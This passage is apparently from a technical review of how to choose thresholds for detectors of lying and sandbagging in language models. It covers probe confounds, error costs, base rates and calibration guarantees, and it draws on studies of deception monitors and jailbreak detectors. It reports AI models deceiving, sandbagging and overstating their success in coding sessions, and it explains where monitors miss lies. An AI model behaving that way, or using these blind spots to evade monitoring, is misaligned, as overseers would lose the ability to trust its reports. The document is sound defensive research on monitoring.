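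The paper also points out that activations can be larger in one body of text than in another, which could stretch the scores without changing their order. A linear probe's raw score is *w*·*a* + *b*, where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. If every activation becomes *k* times larger, the score becomes *k*(*w*·*a*) + *b*. The replies keep their order, but their scores spread out around *b*, so a fixed threshold may end up in the wrong place. For most of their transfer tests, the researchers divided all activations by a single number calculated from the training data, which preserves these differences in size. A user who finds that scores have stretched could start by comparing the average size of the activations in the two settings.

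### Detectors that respond to something other than lying

A probe can use anything that distinguishes lies from honest replies in its training data, including features unrelated to lying. If it relies on such a feature, its scores change when the feature changes.

One such feature is which model wrote the text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes on numerical representations of text to detect *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging when the deceptive and honest texts could come from different models, but only 2% when both came from the same model. They were also good at telling one model's honest text from another's.

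That last test doesn't need any lies. A user can take honest replies from two models, or two settings, and see how well the score separates them. If it separates them well, any AUC that compares lies from one with honest replies from the other is suspect. The AUC has to come from lies and honest replies by the same model.

Wording is harder to deal with, because it can produce a high AUC even within one model. Al Zami and colleagues studied a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B reports whether it knows the answers to hazardous questions. Of the model's 139 lies, 125 are false denials of knowledge, while only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies are denials. A rule that flags every denial, without using activations, would therefore catch 90% of the lies at an FPR of about 7%, for an AUC of 0.916.

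A probe on the reply did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.936, and at a threshold that 1% of Alpaca replies exceed, it flagged none of the 139 lies. On 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer," the probe's AUC was 0.779. Under the bell-curve assumption, catching 90% of those lies would mean also flagging 58% of the honest replies. Lowering the threshold might therefore appear to work on the full dataset, where the AUC is high, but fail wherever honest admissions of ignorance are common.

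Another of their detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.910 on the full dataset. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials. The researchers also found that about one in forty randomly chosen directions in the model's activations had an AUC of 0.926 or more on this dataset, which makes the probe's AUC of 0.936 much less impressive.

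Other researchers could copy a control that Al Zami and colleagues used for models fine-tuned to lie. They gave the fine-tuned model's transcripts to the original model and ran the detector on the original model's activations. If the detector works equally well there, it is responding to the text. On a version of Llama trained to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, one detector had an AUC of 0.861 with the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.629 with the original's, so a large part of the signal depended on the fine-tuned model. The same detector had an AUC of only 0.440 on a version of Mistral trained the same way.

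Judges' scores can be confounded too. Lin and colleagues found that a language model asked to look for sandbagging tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious, with a correlation of −0.66. On a harder topic, where an honest model makes more mistakes, such a judge would probably give honest replies higher suspicion scores.

EleutherAI found that a judge's scores can also depend on its own knowledge. The group picked 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, then paired every question with the same reply claiming not to know the answer. Three judges still ranked the false denials above the true ones, with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether one of the judges could answer the question itself was an even better predictor, with an AUC of about 0.82. A judge that works this way may need more than a new threshold to check a model with very different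 knowledge.

Fiction can cause false alarms even if the way the model lies hasn't changed. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* reports that earlier detectors sometimes flagged harmless creative writing. A story contains many statements that the model knows are false, so whether flagging them is a false alarm depends partly on whether the definition of a lie requires an intention to deceive. Most users would find the alarms a nuisance either way. If the scores of real lies haven't changed, raising the threshold reduces these alarms but also makes the detector miss more lies. It may be better to leave stories out of monitoring, or to include them as honest examples when training the detector.

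*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) attributes about 70% of the differences in probe performance to the instructions given to the model when researchers collect training examples. Choosing instructions to match a particular kind of deception improved accuracy by 20% on average across ten scenarios, so the paper recommends a specialised probe for each threat. However, when Cooney and colleagues trained their reply probe on that paper's more varied data, the probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

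A change of style can make a probe worse at separating honest from deceptive responses, as well as shift its scores. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Their AUCs were at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style changed, so a new threshold would not have been enough. Training on examples in several styles brought the average AUC back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles the probes had not seen. This is good evidence that retraining can fix a problem with style, but the probes also failed to transfer between domains of deception.

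### When the ranking itself fails

New kinds of lie have been a harder problem. Neither longer training nor a wider mix of training data closed the gap between familiar and new kinds of lie for the fine-tuned detectors that Hopkins and colleagues built. Whether training on one kind of lie helped detect another depended mostly on whether the two looked alike on the surface. Training on one task in which the model denied an ability helped detect deliberate mistakes at chess, where the model also pretends to be less able than it is, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

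The researchers' labels may explain part of the change in scores. In some role-play scenarios, the model may believe what its character says, and a model that changes its answer to agree with the user may just have been unsure. When another model checked the labels for one kind of agreement, 46% of them changed.

Random labelling mistakes lower the measured AUC in a predictable way. If lies and honest replies are equally common and a share *e* of each has the wrong label, then

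measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (1 − 2*e*)

If the true AUC were 0.95, as it is for familiar kinds of lie, and a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the measured AUC would be 0.725. That is within the 0.70 to 0.75 range for new kinds of lie, but random mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because they should have lowered the AUC on familiar kinds too. Systematic mistakes could have produced the gap if the detectors learned the patterns of error in their training labels.

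Al Zami and colleagues found a similar fall with probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUC of 0.983 on new examples from that dataset and 0.732 on other datasets. In 6 of the 30 combinations of training and test data, the AUC was below 0.5. More varied training did help in this case, raising the average AUC on an unseen dataset to 0.850 when the probe was trained on all the others.

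They also tested whether better thresholds would help. Setting the threshold separately on each dataset, instead of on Alpaca, changed balanced accuracy by a few hundredths at most. When they allowed false alarms on exactly 1% of each dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on average for any model. For these detectors, poor ranking of replies was a bigger problem than a threshold set on another dataset.

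Some detectors tend to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies on certain test sets. After the competition, EleutherAI ran its five remaining linear probes on 28 test sets. Each probe worked very well on some sets but had a statistically significant reversal on at least one other.

Changing the sign of a detector's scores to correct a reversal in one setting can make the detector worse in another. The organisers' did-you-lie probe had an AUC of 0.338 on Gemma in one of the competition's test sets, and reversing the scores would have raised it to 0.662. In the other test set, the probe's AUC on Gemma was 0.705, and the same change would have lowered it to 0.295. The user would need labelled lies from each setting to know which sign to use, because unlabelled scores don't show whether the detector is reversed.

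The choice of layer can also determine whether lies score higher or lower than honest replies. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at two depths in Llama and tested it on the false denials of knowledge. The AUC was 0.936 at layer 40, as described above, but 0.109 at layer 20. A user who has labels from the new setting could therefore try other layers before giving up on probes, as long as the final test uses replies that were not used to choose the layer.

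A more ambitious approach is to remove the parts of a probe that are specific to its training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* breaks the activations into components and concludes that probes put a lot of weight on those that encode surface features of the training data. The researchers asked a language model to judge from examples which components represented deception more generally, then trained probes on those alone. On a test about reporting insider trading, this closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on an ideal selection of components, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%.

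### From symptom to remedy

The table is for users who have some labelled lies and honest replies from the new setting. More than one row can apply at once.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical replies get different scores in calibration and in use | The two calculations use different tokens, layers or averages | Correct the calculation and set the threshold again |
| AUC unchanged; TPR and FPR both up or both down | All scores have shifted or stretched | Choose a new threshold |
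| FPR up, TPR steady, AUC down | Honest replies now resemble lies, as fiction or honest denials can | Add such replies to the training data; a higher threshold will miss more lies |
| TPR down, FPR steady, AUC down | The model is telling an unfamiliar kind of lie | Train on similar lies or try another detector; a lower threshold will raise more false alarms |
| AUC high overall but low for the same model or the same wording | The detector responds to the model's identity or to wording | Retrain and test on lies and honest replies that share those features |
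| AUC close to 0.5 | The detector has no useful signal in this setting, or the labels are wrong | Check the labels, then change the detector |
| AUC well below 0.5 | The feature that the detector uses has the opposite relation to lying | Try another layer or detector; reverse the scores only where labelled lies support it |

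## Deciding how many false alarms and missed lies to accept

When all the scores have shifted together, a new threshold can restore the old error rates, but the user may need different ones. In setting A, where honest replies have a mean score of 0 and lies a mean of 3, a threshold of 1.5 misses 7% of lies and flags 7% of honest replies. Whether that is better than a higher threshold that misses 23% and flags 1% depends on how common lies are and how much harm each error does. To choose a threshold, a user can assign a weight to each kind of error, limit false alarms, or require the detector to catch some minimum share of lies.

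### Putting a cost on each error

Suppose a false alarm costs C_FP, a missed lie costs C_FN, and a reply has probability *p* of being a lie. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, because the alarm is a mistake only if the reply is honest. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. The alarm is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

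If a missed lie is as bad as 100 false alarms, the user should raise an alarm whenever *p* exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Most replies near that cut-off are honest, but they are still worth checking.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general rule in which correct decisions can also have costs, and warns against measuring costs from different baselines. One public dataset on bank loans assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid and 0 to refusing one who would have defaulted, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. With lie detectors, correct alarms also take up a reviewer's time, which is easy to overlook. If a review costs £5 and an undetected lie does £505 of damage, C_FP is £5 and C_FN is £500 rather than £505, because catching the lie still costs £5. If reviewers recognise only half the lies they see, C_FN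 drops to £247.50 and fewer alarms are worth raising.

Most detectors give a score instead of a reliable probability. The user then needs the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common a given score is among lies than among honest replies. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reply is a lie are the base-rate odds multiplied by this ratio, so the same rule becomes

likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_FP / C_FN)

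In setting A, the likelihood ratio at a score of *s* is e^(3*s* − 4.5). If 0.1% of replies are lies and a missed lie is as bad as 100 false alarms, the cut-off for this ratio is 999 × 0.01, or about 10. The score threshold is then (4.5 + ln 9.99)/3, or about 2.27, which gives an FPR of 1.2% and a TPR of 77%.

In a million replies, this threshold produces about 11,700 false alarms and misses 232 lies, which together are as bad as about 34,900 false alarms. The old threshold of 1.5 misses 67 lies but produces 66,700 false alarms, which together are as bad as about 73,400 false alarms. Having no detector would be as bad as 100,000 false alarms, so the old threshold loses more than half of the detector's possible benefit.

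The next table keeps the same costs and the same score distributions, and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Likelihood-ratio cut-off | Threshold | FPR | TPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | −0.04 | 51% | 99.9% | 66% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.70 | 24% | 98.9% | 31% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 93.4% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 9.99 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.04 | 0.12% | 49% | 3.9% |

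Researchers often test detectors on data in which half the replies are lies. With these costs, the best threshold on such a benchmark flags half of all honest replies. That false alarm rate is reasonable when half the replies are lies, but far too high when only one in a thousand is. A threshold tuned on the benchmark can therefore be wrong in use even if the detector scores honest replies and lies just as it did on the benchmark.

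Detectors that output probabilities have the same problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained their detector on equal numbers of lies and honest replies, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a reply is a lie only when the two are equally common. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds are 999 times lower and the probability is about 0.9%. With a cost ratio of 100, the right threshold on the original probabilities would then be about 0.91, not 0.5. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, which assumes that the distribution of scores stays the same for lies and for honest replies. If the base rate is unknown, it has to be estimated separately.

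People may find it hard to say how much worse a missed lie is than a false alarm, but they don't need an exact figure. In setting A, treating a missed lie as 50 times as bad instead of 100 times raises the threshold by 0.23 and lowers the TPR from 77% to 69%. If people disagree by more than a factor of two, showing them the errors under several assumptions helps. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends evaluating classifiers across a range of thresholds and base rates, and reports that papers at major machine-learning conferences rarely do so.

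### The costs implied by balanced accuracy

Choosing the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy gives the false alarm rate and the miss rate equal weight. Maximizing *Youden's index*, a measure popular in medicine that equals the TPR minus the FPR, always gives the same threshold. In setting A that threshold is 1.5, where the likelihood ratio is 1.

Under the cost rule, a cut-off of 1 is right if lies and honest replies are equally common and the two errors are equally bad. Otherwise, it is right only if the difference in frequency exactly offsets the difference in severity. For example, if 0.1% of replies are lies, a cut-off of 1 is right only if a missed lie is 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

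Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, compares ways of choosing a cut-off for a medical test, using an invented example of 120 people. Youden's index gave the same cut-off whether 25% or 75% of them were ill. When Smits instead weighted false positives and missed cases equally, the best cut-off was higher in the healthier group. Smits still thinks the index can suit screening for a rare disease, if a positive result only means a visit to the doctor. It might also suit a lie detector whose alarms trigger an automatic check that takes few resources, but probably not one whose alarms block a reply or start an investigation.

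### Why most alarms may be false

The precision of a detector follows from its two error rates and the base rate:

precision = (base rate × TPR) / (base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR)

Suppose a detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% checks a million replies, of which 1,000 are lies. It catches 800 lies and raises 9,990 false alarms, so its precision is 7.4%. Someone reviewing the flagged replies would read about 12 honest ones for every lie, even though the detector's balanced accuracy is almost 0.90.

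Detectors built for other purposes show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUC of 0.879, but with a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for each correct one if 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%. Three of the detectors flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so their precision also depended on the mix of harmless runs. A lie detector could similarly flag honest denials more often than other honest statements.

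*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for false citations, points out that the ratio of TPR to FPR determines which tool has the higher precision, whatever the base rate. But the base rate can change which tool's errors do less harm overall. Suppose one detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, another has 60% and 1%, and a missed lie does as much harm as 100 false alarms. The first detector's errors do about twice as much harm as the second's at a base rate of 0.1%, but about a seventh as much at 10%.

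Nobody knows precisely how often AI models lie in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, found severe cases of agents overstating their success in 1.8% of real coding sessions, though some may have been careless claims rather than lies. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses to a representative set of conversations.

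That 2.1% is the share of responses the monitor flagged, which may differ from the share that were deceptive. On a separate internal dataset, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a TPR of 84%. If both figures held in ordinary use, about 2% of responses were deceptive. But if only 0.5% were deceptive and the TPR was the same, an FPR of 1.7% would have produced just as many alarms, with a precision of 20%. We can't use the internal dataset's precision to tell which case is true, because precision depends on how many of the conversations in that dataset were deceptive.

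A threshold can be the right choice even if its precision is low. In setting A with a base rate of 0.1%, the threshold with the lowest expected loss has a precision of 6.2%. Requiring half the alarms to be correct would raise the threshold to about 3.4 and lower the TPR from 77% to 35%.

Researchers can sometimes measure how much precision a monitor needs. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) studied alarms about errors in a model's reasoning and measured how often a false alarm turned a correct solution into a wrong one. For Llama-3.1-8B, this happened 13% to 23% of the time, so 56% to 59% of alarms had to be correct for the monitor to break even. In another case, a monitor could help overall even if more than 70% of its alarms were false. These break-even figures are averages over all alarms, so a monitor can help overall even when the alarms just above its threshold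 do more harm than good. Raising the threshold would then improve it.

### Limiting false alarms

An organisation that can't agree on how to weigh false alarms against missed lies usually knows how many alarms its staff can review. It can set a maximum FPR and choose the threshold with the highest TPR within that limit. Statisticians call this the *Neyman–Pearson criterion*. Because lowering a threshold never lowers the TPR, the organisation can choose the lowest threshold that keeps the FPR within the limit.

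Suppose reviewers can handle 200 alarms a day from 100,000 replies, 100 of which are lies. In setting A, a threshold of about 2.97 reaches that limit, catching 51 lies and raising 149 false alarms, an FPR of 0.15%. An FPR of 1%, which many lie-detection papers use, would produce 999 false alarms a day, about five times as many alarms as the reviewers could handle.

Large deployments may need far stricter limits on false alarms. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to human reviewers. These alerts came from at most about one session in 10,000, and many were caused by deliberate tests. An FPR of 1% on those sessions would have produced at least 100,000 false alarms.

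Choosing a limit on the FPR still implies a judgment about how bad a missed lie is compared with a false alarm. In setting A, an FPR of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, where the likelihood ratio is about 12. At a base rate of 0.1%, this threshold is best if a missed lie is about 84 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 10%, it is best only if a missed lie is less bad than a false alarm, which few users would accept. Anyone who adopts the conventional 1% should check what it implies at their own base rate.

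A detector that meets the limit on a sample may still exceed it in use. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports that classifiers tuned to keep the measured error rate within a limit often have a much higher true rate, so sample size matters.

### Requiring a minimum TPR

If a missed lie could do serious damage, the user may prefer to fix the TPR and accept the false alarms that result. Catching the last few lies greatly increases the number of false alarms. In setting A, a TPR of 95% requires an FPR of 8.8%, 99% requires 25%, and 99.9% requires 54%.

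Hollinsworth and colleagues chose thresholds this way for the probe they used in training language models. A lie that the probe missed during training could earn a reward, which might teach the model to tell more lies of that kind.

This approach needs labelled lies, whereas a user can limit the false positive rate with honest replies alone. Also, a threshold that catches 95% of known lies may catch far fewer lies of an unfamiliar kind.

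Some users want both a high TPR and a high precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical actions by language models, sets targets of at least 75% TPR and at least 70% precision when 8% of cases are unethical. None of the models it evaluated had the balance it considers necessary for reliable use. At that base rate, meeting both targets requires an FPR of 2.8% or less at a TPR of 75%. The detector in setting A would meet both, since its FPR at that TPR is 1%. At a base rate of 0.1%, however, the same targets would require an FPR of about 0.03% or less, and no threshold in setting A would meet them. The user would have to relax a target, find a better detector or add a second check.

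### Choosing what to count

An FPR of 5% means little until the user says 5% of what. A detector can score individual tokens, replies, conversations or whole tasks, and false alarms accumulate as smaller units combine into larger ones. If each honest reply has probability *p* of raising an alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in *n* honest replies is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

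If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each reply, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6% over five replies, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses these figures to argue that error rates for single examples can't show how often a monitor will interrupt a task.

Alarms in one conversation are unlikely to be independent, because the replies share a topic and a style. Without independence, if each of *n* replies has a probability *p* of raising an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is between *p* and *n* × *p*, capped at 1. For ten replies at 5% each, the chance is 5% if the alarms always occur together and 50% if no two ever do.

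The upper bound guarantees that limiting the FPR to 0.5% per reply keeps it at or below 5% per ten-reply conversation. In setting A, this limit raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.58 and cuts the TPR per reply from 91% to 66%. The TPR per conversation may fall less when a conversation contains several lies, because the detector has several chances to catch one.

The reply probe averages token scores before applying the threshold, so false alarms do not accumulate this way within a reply. If any single token could raise an alarm, an FPR of 1% per token would become 87% for a 200-token reply, assuming independent tokens.

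The right unit for counting errors is usually whatever an alarm causes the user to review or block. If a reviewer reads the whole conversation after any alarm, five alarms in one conversation create about as much work as one, so the unit is the conversation. If each alarm blocks a reply, the unit is the reply. The user also has to decide how to count a conversation that contains a lie but where only an honest reply raised an alarm. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation may find the lie even though the detector missed it.

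The base rate must use the same unit as the error rates. If coding sessions have 50 replies each and 1.8% of sessions contain a single lie, the base rate is 1.8% per session but only 0.036% per reply. Combining the per-session rate with a per-reply FPR would greatly overstate precision.

Gao found that a monitor can rank single attempts well but fail when attempts are grouped. The study tested activation monitors that predict whether an agent will follow an attacker's instructions. One had an AUC of 0.922 when ranking single attempts. Gao then grouped ten attempts at the same task into one case and set the threshold so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 5% of cases. At that threshold, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

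### How the purpose changes the threshold

Human review usually requires a limit on false alarms, because reviewers have little time and may stop taking alarms seriously if nearly all are false. Filtering training data can tolerate many more. If a million replies include 1,000 lies, a filter with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% would remove 800 of the lies and about 1% of the honest replies, reducing the share of lies from 0.1% to 0.02%. Losing 1% of the honest replies matters little if the losses are spread evenly, but it could matter if they are mostly fiction or honest admissions of ignorance, since the model would then see too little of either.

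Precision matters much more if the user wants to *keep* the flagged items, for example to build a collection of real lies. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) gives an example from searching for text in rare languages. If 10,000 of 100 billion documents are relevant, a classifier that finds 9,900 of them with an FPR of only 0.01% also collects 10 million irrelevant ones, which makes the collection useless.

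The requirements are different again for showing that a model does *not* hold a belief. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many in an audit, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. A moderately good detector can satisfy the weak hope, but the strong hope depends mainly on how many lies the detector misses.

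Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies it, and the detector raises no alarm. With a TPR of 31% and an FPR of 1%, the probability that the model has the goal falls only to 41%. To bring it down to 5%, the detector needs a TPR of about 95%, whether the FPR is 1% or 10%. The auditor should therefore use a much lower threshold than a review team would, even though the detector will then sometimes raise an alarm on an honest model.

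Asking more questions helps only if the detector's misses are fairly independent. If they were fully independent, a detector with a TPR of 31% would miss all ten lies only 2.4% of the time. But a probe that doesn't respond to a particular kind of denial may miss every such denial, however many times the auditor asks.

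## Setting the threshold from honest replies

Once a user has chosen a maximum FPR and the unit it applies to, honest replies alone are enough to set the threshold. This is the most common procedure, and Cooney and colleagues followed it when they used replies to everyday Alpaca instructions. The user takes four steps:

1. Collect honest replies that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score each of them exactly as the detector will score new replies.
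3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Put the threshold at the score that the permitted share of the replies exceed.

With 1,000 honest replies and a maximum FPR of 1%, the threshold is the 11th-largest score, because ten replies score higher.

Because the procedure uses only honest replies, it does not guarantee any particular TPR. In setting A, an FPR of 1% puts the threshold at 2.33, and the detector catches 75% of lies. If the mean score of the model's lies fell from 3 to 1.5, the threshold would stay at 2.33, but the detector would catch only 20% of them.

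Lies mistakenly included in the calibration set also lower the TPR. If 1% of the calibration replies in setting A were lies, the threshold would rise to about 2.67 and the TPR would fall from 75% to 63%. Correcting this takes little labelling because only the highest scores determine the threshold. A reviewer can read the replies from the highest score downwards, discard the lies, and stop at the honest reply that sets the threshold, after reading about 20 of the 1,000 replies in this example. This only works if the reviewer can recognise the lies.

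### How many honest replies are enough

A threshold that 1% of the calibration replies exceed may have a true FPR above 1% even if the setting stays the same, because the threshold depends on which replies were sampled. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each, about half of them from the class that should not raise an alarm. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR at or below 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true FPR above 5%. Choosing the threshold by the average FPR over five parts of the data did no better.

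They choose a slightly higher threshold, using a calculation that works for any detector. Let α be the maximum FPR, and let *c* be the score that exactly a share α of all honest replies exceed. The user doesn't know *c*, but any threshold below it has an FPR above α.

Suppose the user has *m* independent honest replies and puts the threshold at the *r*-th largest score. The threshold is below *c* only if fewer than *r* of the calibration replies score above *c*. Each reply has a probability α of doing so, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

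P(true FPR > α) = P(Binomial(*m*, α) ≤ *r* − 1)

The user chooses an acceptable risk δ of exceeding the maximum FPR, often 5%, and takes the largest *r* that keeps this risk at or below δ. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the user accepts false alarms on up to 1% of honest replies, and a chance of up to 5% that an unlucky calibration set produces a higher rate.

The most cautious choice is *r* = 1, which puts the threshold at the highest honest score. The true FPR then exceeds α only if all *m* replies score below *c*, which has probability (1 − α)^*m*. Setting this to at most δ gives the minimum number of replies:

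*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Maximum FPR | Honest replies needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.15% | 1,996 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 0.15% row uses the FPR limit for the review team in the previous section, which could check 200 alarms a day. With fewer replies than the table requires, even the highest honest score is too low a threshold to support the claim, so the user must accept a higher FPR or less confidence.

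With only the minimum number of honest replies, the threshold is usually much stricter than it needs to be, so the detector misses more lies. The table below shows this for a maximum FPR of 1%, using setting A for the TPR. The "typical" FPR is the median over possible calibration sets, and the TPR is the value at that FPR.

| Honest replies | Threshold | Chance that true FPR exceeds 1% | Typical true FPR | TPR in setting A |
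|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Largest score | 5.0% | 0.23% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 5th-largest | 2.9% | 0.47% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th-largest | 4.6% | 0.84% | 73% |
| 1,000, no allowance for chance | 11th-largest | 58% | 1.07% | 76% |

With 1,000 honest replies, the fifth-largest score is the right threshold because the sixth-largest would have a 6.6% chance of exceeding the limit. Four calibration replies score above the threshold, rather than the ten that a 1% rate might suggest. This protection lowers TPR by about ten percentage points, but the user can recover most of that loss by collecting more honest replies, which are usually much easier to find than lies.

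The calculation assumes that the calibration replies are independent and come from the same distribution as the honest replies the detector will score in use. Gao, whose audit of agent monitors relies on the same guarantee, points out that repeated attempts at one task do not count as independent examples. A thousand replies to 20 prompts may therefore support a much weaker claim than a thousand replies to a thousand different prompts.

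### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal methods* are another popular way to turn scores into decisions with a known error rate. Here, the threshold is the *k*-th largest score among *m* honest replies, where *k* is (*m* + 1) × α rounded down and α is the FPR limit. With 1,000 honest replies and a 1% limit, the threshold is the tenth-largest score and the expected FPR is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

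That expectation is an average over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn. For any one set, the binomial formula gives a 46% chance that the true FPR is above 1%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that buys one expensive set of clean examples and builds a detector from it. The guarantee means that such companies will do well on average, which may not satisfy a company with an unlucky dataset. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) makes the same distinction and includes software for the stronger guarantee.

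*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) concludes that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for a target error rate of 10%, but less so for the low rates common in monitoring. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of the true error rate is about α(1 − α)/(*m* + 2), where α is the target and *m* is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points for a 10% target, or about a tenth of the target, and 0.31 points for a 1% target, or nearly a third. Bates and colleagues warn that a threshold with a 1% target can have a true FPR above 1.5% even with 1,600 examples. By the binomial formula, the chance of this is about 3%.

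The guarantee from Neyman–Pearson classification holds if the user fixes the rank before looking at the scores. A user who tries several thresholds before choosing one needs a bound that covers all of them at once, which Bates and colleagues also provide. With 1,000 examples, using the 25th-largest score as the threshold gives an expected FPR of 2.5%. At 90% confidence, the FPR is at most about 3.1% if the user fixed that rank in advance, and at most 3.8% under the bound that covers every rank.

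### Honest replies from the wrong source

All these guarantees fail if the honest replies the detector sees in use differ from those in the calibration set. Lie-detection studies seldom report the FPR that a threshold produced in a new setting, so the clearest evidence of this failure comes from detectors built for other purposes.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The main detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. The researchers set a threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to real users' harmless prompts from ToxicChat. The FPR on the ToxicChat prompts was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four chat models the detector monitored.

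They also tested a linear probe, two other detectors that use the model's internals, and a simpler one based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The detection rates in the table are averages over the four models and twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Detector | FPR on real-user prompts, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks detected, ToxicChat threshold |
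|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 12% to 20% | 84% | 57% |
| GradSafe | 8% to 30% | 78% | 53% |
| HiddenDetect | 3% to 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Perplexity | 12% to 17% | 30% | 20% |

Setting the threshold on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead brought MTK's FPR on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama-2, its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, which shows how much the original rate had depended on excess false alarms. At a stricter FPR limit of 1%, none of the detectors that use the model's internals caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average, although their average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

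The mismatch can also make a threshold too strict. When monitoring Mistral, HiddenDetect had an FPR of only 2.6%, and setting its threshold on ToxicChat raised its detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%. This was unusual. On WildChat, a second collection of real-user prompts, the Dolly thresholds produced FPRs above the 5% limit in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

Chance does not explain most of these failures well. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that the small calibration set could plausibly account for FPRs up to about 9%, and most of the results were higher. When they calibrated MTK on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak changed little, so disguised attacks among the supposedly harmless prompts don't seem to be the reason either.

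For MTK and the linear probe, this may be partly because the harmless examples used to build the detectors included other Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts would then score as especially harmless, and a threshold set on them would be too low for harmless prompts from other sources. Users of lie detectors should therefore be wary of taking training and calibration replies from the same source, even if no reply appears in both. GradSafe was not built with Dolly prompts and still went well over the limit, so there must be other causes too.

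Jailbreaks that add a suffix to a harmful request also show that an FPR limit can be a poor guide to the detection rate. On Llama-2, MTK ranked these attacks well, with an AUC of 0.942, but it caught only 11% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Nearly all the attacks scored in the narrow range between the thresholds for those two FPRs, which nobody could have known from the harmless prompts.

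### Safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones

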